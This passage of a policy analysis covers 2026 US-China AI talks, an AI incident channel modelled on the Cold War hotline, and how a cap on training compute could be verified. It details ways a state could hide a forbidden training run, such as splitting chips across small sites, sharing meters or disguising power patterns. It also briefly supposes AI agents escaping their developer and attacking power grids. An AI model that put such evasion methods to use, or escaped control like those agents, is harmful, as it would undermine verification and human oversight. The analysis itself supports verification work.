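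It is unclear how far the dialogue had progressed by then. Both September accounts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments counted the New York talks as an earlier one. But Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported Bessent as saying that the two countries were still establishing the dialogue. Yonhap took the promised November exchange to be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, the dialogue's first session after the September summit was part of a meeting that also covered tariffs, fentanyl and Taiwan.

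The administration has also restricted what the dialogue may become. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules in Shenzhen. This position still allows a bilateral limit, which needn't involve any global body, but it makes it harder to bring in the other countries that such a limit would eventually need.

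### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, his descriptions of the promise vary. After speaking of "any military decisions", he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and then that no major operation should be "launched" without a human being involved.

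The last version is much weaker than the first. It would be met even if a general ordered an offensive and autonomous drones chose all the targets, because a human would have launched the operation. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in 2024. An officer who has to approve 200 targets in an hour is involved in every decision, but has an average of only 18 seconds to make each one.

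China has not clearly confirmed any of these versions. Its official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Neither this account nor a longer Xinhua version published the same evening mentions military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with what Bessent described, and China may have seen no need to publish the rest. But both governments put the nuclear statement in writing in 2024, so that older, narrower promise is firmer.

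The longer version also refers to "security risks" where the other has "safety risks". The Chinese word *anquan* means both, so two delegations could discuss AI *anquan* for some time without noticing that they mean different dangers. An American who hears "safety" may think of a model that escapes its developer's control, while a Chinese official may think of hackers, foreign influence or threats to the Party. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September Xi had spoken of guarding against the "misuse or malicious use" of AI, which is a different problem from loss of control.

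Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Nobody has said whether a cyberattack counts as a major military action, or whether the rule covers AI that recommends targets. The Trump administration had already refused to promise Anthropic that it would keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, so it presumably reads the rule narrowly. The understanding covers only armed forces, so it would not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face or to a company that lost control of a model while training it.

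### Why trade officials lead the talks

The American delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks came from the White House's security staff and the State Department, but the Treasury took the lead in 2026. Neither government has explained the change. The most likely reason is that the economic negotiators were already meeting. He Lifeng, Scott Bessent and Jamieson Greer had represented their countries in tariff talks since May 2025, when the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named all three.

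By then the export controls on chips and rare earths were already part of the trade talks. The autumn 2025 truce, in which each side suspended some of its controls, also covered fentanyl, access to China's market and Chinese retaliation against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). A year later AI itself was on the agenda too. It is item seven on China's September list.

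This arrangement has advantages because both presidents pay attention to the talks and the negotiators can offer something in return for restraint. If China expects to remain behind, it has little reason to limit its AI in exchange for an American limit alone, but it might do so if the United States also offered chips or lower tariffs. Security officials who could discuss only safety could not make that offer.

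The disadvantage is that a dispute over something else can stop the talks. China suspended climate talks and several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. The current tariff truce expires in January 2027, and *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Greer was still pressing China in November to keep its promises on rare earths. A trade ministry is most likely to stop responding when relations are bad, which is when a warning channel is most valuable.

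The chip dispute has not stopped the talks so far. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen even though the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten its chip restrictions three days earlier. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", but said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Officials can probably keep a warning channel separate from the chip dispute if they want to. They could not separate a cap on training runs from it, because caps and chip controls both limit how much computing power a country can use. Trade officials therefore seem well placed to reach a modest agreement, but they would have to settle the chip dispute to reach a serious one.

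### The hotline as a test

Some people have compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Analysts told CBS News that the new arrangements matter because they create habits and working groups that could keep a dispute from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise want the two governments to get used to talking before they need to. Sceptics answer that the promises are easy to make and not binding. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) described Xi's visit as "more pomp than substance".

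The original hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive and Moscow broadcast some of them on the radio to save time. The following June, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a short memorandum that specified a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link through Tangier, and the equipment at each end. The line was working by the end of August, and operators tested it constantly.

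It didn't define an emergency or oblige anyone to send a message. Duties of that kind came later, in separate agreements.

| Arrangement | When it applies | What each side must do |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | In an emergency, as either leader judges it | Keep its end working and take messages promptly to its leader |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Mainly after an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, or when warning systems detect unidentified objects, if either could lead to nuclear war | Tell the other side immediately |
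| Incidents at sea agreement, 1972 | When warships and military aircraft operate near each other | Avoid collisions and mock attacks, and review incidents every year |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | After an "AI incident", which neither government has defined | Nothing that either government has published |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a telegraph line in 1963 and took another eight years to agree on a duty to report nuclear accidents, so the vagueness of the September accounts is not a good reason to dismiss them. But the AI channel lacks even an equivalent of that line. Nobody has announced who will answer messages, how they will be sent, or how soon they must reach someone with authority.

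During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Johnson used the hotline to explain to Moscow why American aircraft had taken off towards the *Liberty*, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. An AI channel could help prevent similar misunderstandings. If American AI agents escaped their developer's control and broke into Chinese power companies, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack. Washington could use the channel to quickly tell Beijing that the agents were not acting for the government and explain how to block them.

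But the Chinese would have to believe the message, and a government that had ordered the attack would send the same one. The hotline had this weakness too. When Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. A convincing message about runaway AI would need evidence that outsiders could check, such as the agents' records, which a company might be reluctant to give to a foreign government.

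China's record with hotlines is also discouraging. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials by telephone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries had a defence telephone link by then. Chinese officials seem to have thought that answering quickly would weaken their position, and new equipment doesn't change that. But the September list includes a promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which may be a better sign than the AI channel.

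The hotline is a very weak precedent for slowing down. It made communication safer, but the arms race continued, and the Soviet Union went from roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads when the line opened to about 40,000 in 1986. The two countries did sign a partial ban on nuclear tests within weeks of the hotline memorandum, but both agreements probably came from fear left over from the Cuban crisis, rather than one leading to the other.

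Promises alone are also weak evidence of restraint, and neither president has promised to hold back. A government that intends to race benefits when its rival holds back, so it has every reason to make the same friendly statements as a government that intends to cooperate. A friendly summit therefore does not by itself supply the trust that a stag hunt requires.

As sceptics argue, nothing agreed in 2026 restrains the AI race, though the agreements may still help with accidents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will probably spend most of their time on the future of the tariff truce. Neither country would weaken its position in AI by naming an office at its end of the channel, exchanging a test message and agreeing on two or three examples of an incident. If they can't do this while relations are fairly good, the channel is unlikely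 to work in a crisis.

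## Could a stronger agreement be verified?

The promises Washington and Beijing made in 2026 don't require either side to prove anything, but a cap on training runs would. Suppose both governments promise that no developer on their territory will use more than 10²⁷ operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros) in a single training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, so a 10²⁷ cap is lenient. To believe the promise, each government would need to know where the other country's AI chips are, where new chips go when they leave the factory, and what the chips in known data centres are doing.

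### What a forbidden run would need

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates what a run of this size would require on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision, and Parshall assumes that a developer gets 40% of that in practice. About 20,000 chips running continuously would reach the cap in two years. With cooling, they would draw 32 megawatts (MW), as much as 26,000 American homes, and use about 570 million kilowatt-hours in total. Finishing in three months would take about 160,000 chips drawing 260 MW.

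Twenty thousand chips is not many by the industry's standards. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia probably has about four times as much computing power, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 more than 50 times as much. A cheat could hide the chips in one secret data centre, across many small sites, or in part of a known data centre.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods of detecting violations by how much cooperation they need from the suspected country. The table sorts the main methods the same way and shows how developed each one is.

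| Method | What the suspected country must allow | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | In use |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Nothing | In use |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection and a safe way to report | Protected in some places, such as California |
| Monitoring of the power grid | Access to utilities' data | In use against electricity theft |
| Chip registry | Access to factory and sales records | Not built, though companies keep records |
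| Inspections | Entry to data centres and laboratories | Could begin now |
| Power meters at data centres | A meter on the supply cable | Tested in simulation |
| Network taps and chips that log their use | Devices inside the data centre | Designs and early research |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Code, data and saved models | Proposed |

### Secret data centres

A data centre is recognisable in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. One of about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One of about 1 MW can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample of satellite images but missed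 all four smaller ones. They caution that this is a single test and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Satellites would therefore probably find a 32 MW site that nobody had tried to disguise, but it is much less clear whether they would find a disguised one. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and this run needs only 20,000.

The electricity use is harder to disguise than the building. Sixteen H100s draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as 20 households, while most businesses use far less power at night than during the day. A group of chips with its own meter would therefore stand out. The chips could share a larger customer's meter, but Parshall assumes that someone would notice unless that customer used at least five times as much power as the chips. Only about 50 industrial sites in the United States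 are big enough to hide all 20,000 chips, and these sites, such as refineries and steel mills, already report a great deal about their operations.

A cheat could instead split the run among small groups of chips that exchange results only occasionally. About 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 chips. But a large run needs many groups, and inspectors need to find only one to discover it. The table shows Parshall's estimates of how many random inspections a year would be needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one group within two years.

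| Size of run | Groups of 16 chips | Inspections a year | Groups of 2,048 chips | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 12 | 77 |

The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so even the largest number of inspections is feasible. The number needed would rise if inspectors sometimes overlooked the chips, or if cheats hid small groups of chips inside very large hosts. This kind of search has a precedent in British Columbia, where illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much as 16 chips. The utility compared the power leaving its substations with customers' meter readings and cut the theft by more than 80%.

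But Parshall's method assumes that the utilities' data can be trusted, which is fair when a government is policing its own companies. A government that was itself cheating could falsify the readings or give the site its own generators, a possibility that Parshall leaves for later work. Grid monitoring would help the United States and China enforce the cap at home, but would do much less to reassure either country that the other was complying.

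A chip registry would avoid some of this problem by starting at the factory. So few companies make advanced chips and the memory they need that inspectors could follow each new chip until someone installs it. China would have to open its own factories to inspectors too, and might not want to reveal how well they are doing.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect further work to trace most of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for, and the forbidden run would need 2% of that million.

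### Data centres that everyone knows about

A government that wanted to cheat might do best to use a declared data centre, because its heavy power use wouldn't raise suspicion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic inspections as feasible now. Inspectors can count the chips and see how they are connected. But they can't watch continuously, and a rack of chips looks the same whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

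Power-meter readings may show whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering customers produces no such rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre with a meter outside the operator's control. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

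They also tried eight disguises. The most effective was varying the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. The disguise also meant that training needed about two to four times as much computing power. The method has not yet been tested in a real data centre, though, and it detects training of any size, so it suits a site where the operator has promised to do none at all.

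To find out how large a training run was, inspectors need records of what the chips did. A chip could keep its own log and sign it cryptographically, but then both governments would have to trust the chip. China might suspect a back door in an American-made chip, and a state with physical access to the chip might extract its secret keys.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this. Devices on every cable into or out of the data centre would record a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matched the hash. This is meant to make it infeasible to get a secretly trained model out of the building through the cables. So far this is only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team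 of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Auditors could also repeat part of a model's training. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds. An auditor picks a stretch between two copies, runs it again with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the second copy. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

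This can't reveal work that the developer never declared, so the auditor also has to account for the chips' time. The accounts would have to be very accurate, because at a site the size of Colossus 2, someone could complete the forbidden run in two years with less than 2% of the site's computing power.

Re-running the work would expose a developer's code and data. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues suggest using a special data centre that both governments have checked, which could do the calculations without revealing these secrets but would have to be built first.

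No method is reliable enough alone, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of methods. If three methods each had a 60% chance of catching a cheat, and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would succeed. In practice the failures may be related, because a government that has falsified its chip registry will probably also know which buildings to keep inspectors out of.

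### Spies and whistleblowers

A secret run needs people as well as chips. Parshall estimates that repairs at 130 small sites would keep one or two technicians busy full-time, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice the unusual equipment. Any of them could report it, and an insider can also reveal the run's purpose, which can't be determined from power use alone.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a company than a government. An engineer in a Chinese military laboratory who spoke out would risk a long prison sentence or worse, and an American with a security clearance could also go to prison. A government may also learn of a violation from a spy but be unable to prove it without exposing the source.

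### Why the cap would wear out

Governments would limit computing power because they can measure it, but their main concern is what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or 169-fold over two years. If training became more efficient at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, and the cheat would need about 120 chips instead of 20,000.

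That is almost certainly too pessimistic, because the falling cost also reflects cheaper chips, price competition and better ways of running finished models. The rate at which prices are falling is also uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Parshall estimates that training methods now improve about threefold a year, and assumes 50% a year if a treaty also restricts research. The table shows what a two-year training run starting two years from now would need to produce a model as good as today's 10²⁷ model.

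| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Operations | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (research restricted) | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 8,800 | 14 MW |
| 3-fold (as now) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2,200 | 3.6 MW |
| 13-fold (if the whole fall in cost came from training) | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 120 | 0.2 MW |

None of these runs would break the original cap, so the governments would have to keep lowering it, and the forbidden runs would become easier to hide. At a threefold gain a year, it would take about 13 months for the site to shrink below 10 MW, the smallest size that satellites can reliably spot. With research restricted, it would take nearly three years.

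Fast progress also makes long training runs less useful. A two-year run is pointless if someone who starts later with better methods and chips will finish first. Parshall calculates that, at today's rate of progress, the longest run worth starting takes about four and a half months. To reach 10²⁷ operations in that time, a cheat would need about 107,000 chips drawing more than 170 MW, which is much harder to hide than a smaller cluster running for longer.

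In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to cover research on algorithms as well as computing power. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including search warrants, reviews of training code and whistleblowers, but not all are ready to use. Research is harder to monitor than a data centre because a valuable idea may be only a few lines of code.

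A cap on training runs also misses some ways of making AI more capable. Some models do better when they spend longer reasoning about a question, which takes no new training run. A cheat could also improve a downloaded open-weight model, which takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. The cap could delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability but would do little to stop it from spreading afterwards.

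### What arms control can teach

In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Better monitoring instruments would not have settled the argument over who should give up an advantage first. An AI agreement could fail the same way if the United States insisted on keeping its lead until inspectors had mapped all of China's data centres.

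Later nuclear agreements had better verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares countries' records of nuclear material with what its inspectors find, and also uses cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. A chip registry combined with inspections would allow a similar comparison for chips. Environmental sampling works because traces of enriched uranium can stay in a building for years, but it has no equivalent for chips, which keep no trace of their past calculations.

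Accounting for declared nuclear material can also give false reassurance. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq secretly worked on uranium enrichment at Tuwaitha while inspectors visited other buildings in the same complex.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a more discouraging lesson from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted, but no such measurement can show whether an AI system is dangerous. A cap on computing power partly avoids this problem because chips and electricity are physical. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI development could be about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons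 was. This preparation includes building an incomplete inspection system early, so that governments can expand it quickly when they want to.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Verification is difficult partly because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but they disagreed about commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A large data centre is as easy to see as a missile silo, but, as with a fermenter, it is hard to tell what it is being used for.

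### What inspectors would learn

The records that show whether a country is keeping to the cap would also interest foreign spies. They could reveal how a company organises its training, how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, and where the bottlenecks are. Knowing the bottlenecks would be especially useful to a rival planning sabotage.

Daley thinks this could set off a vicious circle. A government that fears spying withholds data, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI could make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same records. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what it has disclosed, but thinks nobody has yet shown that they can work against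 a hostile state.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes accepting much of the exposure by letting American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and computing records. The companies already keep most of these records, and the paper argues that determined states can already steal their secrets. With that access, inspectors could check compliance with rules that can't be verified with a power meter, such as a limit on AI systems doing AI research. However, the US government has spent years trying to stop such theft and is unlikely to invite Chinese officials into Anthropic's offices. The inspectors would also see only the companies they knew about, so both governments would still have to count chips to look for secret projects.

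How much doubt to accept is a political decision. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes.

### Whether they need to trust each other

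Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments can do without trust if cheating is likely enough to be discovered and the penalty is large enough. Parshall cites a rule that cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is less than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, the chance must be 95%.

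The necessary level of verification depends on what a government expects from a secret training run. If it expects a lead of a few months, the risk of losing access to foreign chips or markets may well deter it. If it expects a decisive advantage over every rival, it might try even with a small chance of success, and it wouldn't fear a penalty that it could escape by winning. The people most worried about superintelligence therefore need the strictest verification.

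Inspectors also have to find the run before the developer has finished and copied the model, because after that it is too late to prevent anything. If they inspect often enough to have a 95% chance of finding the run within two years, they have only about a 53% chance of finding it in the first six months.

Sceptics doubt that any verification scheme could keep up with better algorithms and training runs spread across many sites. Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that these two trends make it hard to exempt even small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as training requires less computing power. Military secrecy is another obstacle, because no government will let a rival search all its bases.

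The sceptics are probably right that a permanent cap couldn't be verified. For a few years, though, a cap on the very largest training runs could probably be verified well enough to deter a government that doesn't expect superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage. The biggest weakness at first would be cheating inside declared data centres, because the best methods for detecting it are still designs or simulations. More engineering could improve those methods, but there is no obvious way to stop algorithms from getting better.

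In November 2026 a group that included American and Chinese researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more research and testing on verification methods that both countries could accept. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out nuclear-test monitoring methods that later became part of the 1996 test-ban treaty. AI is changing too fast to wait two decades, but the two governments could start by putting meters and network taps in one data centre in each country, without first agreeing on a cap.
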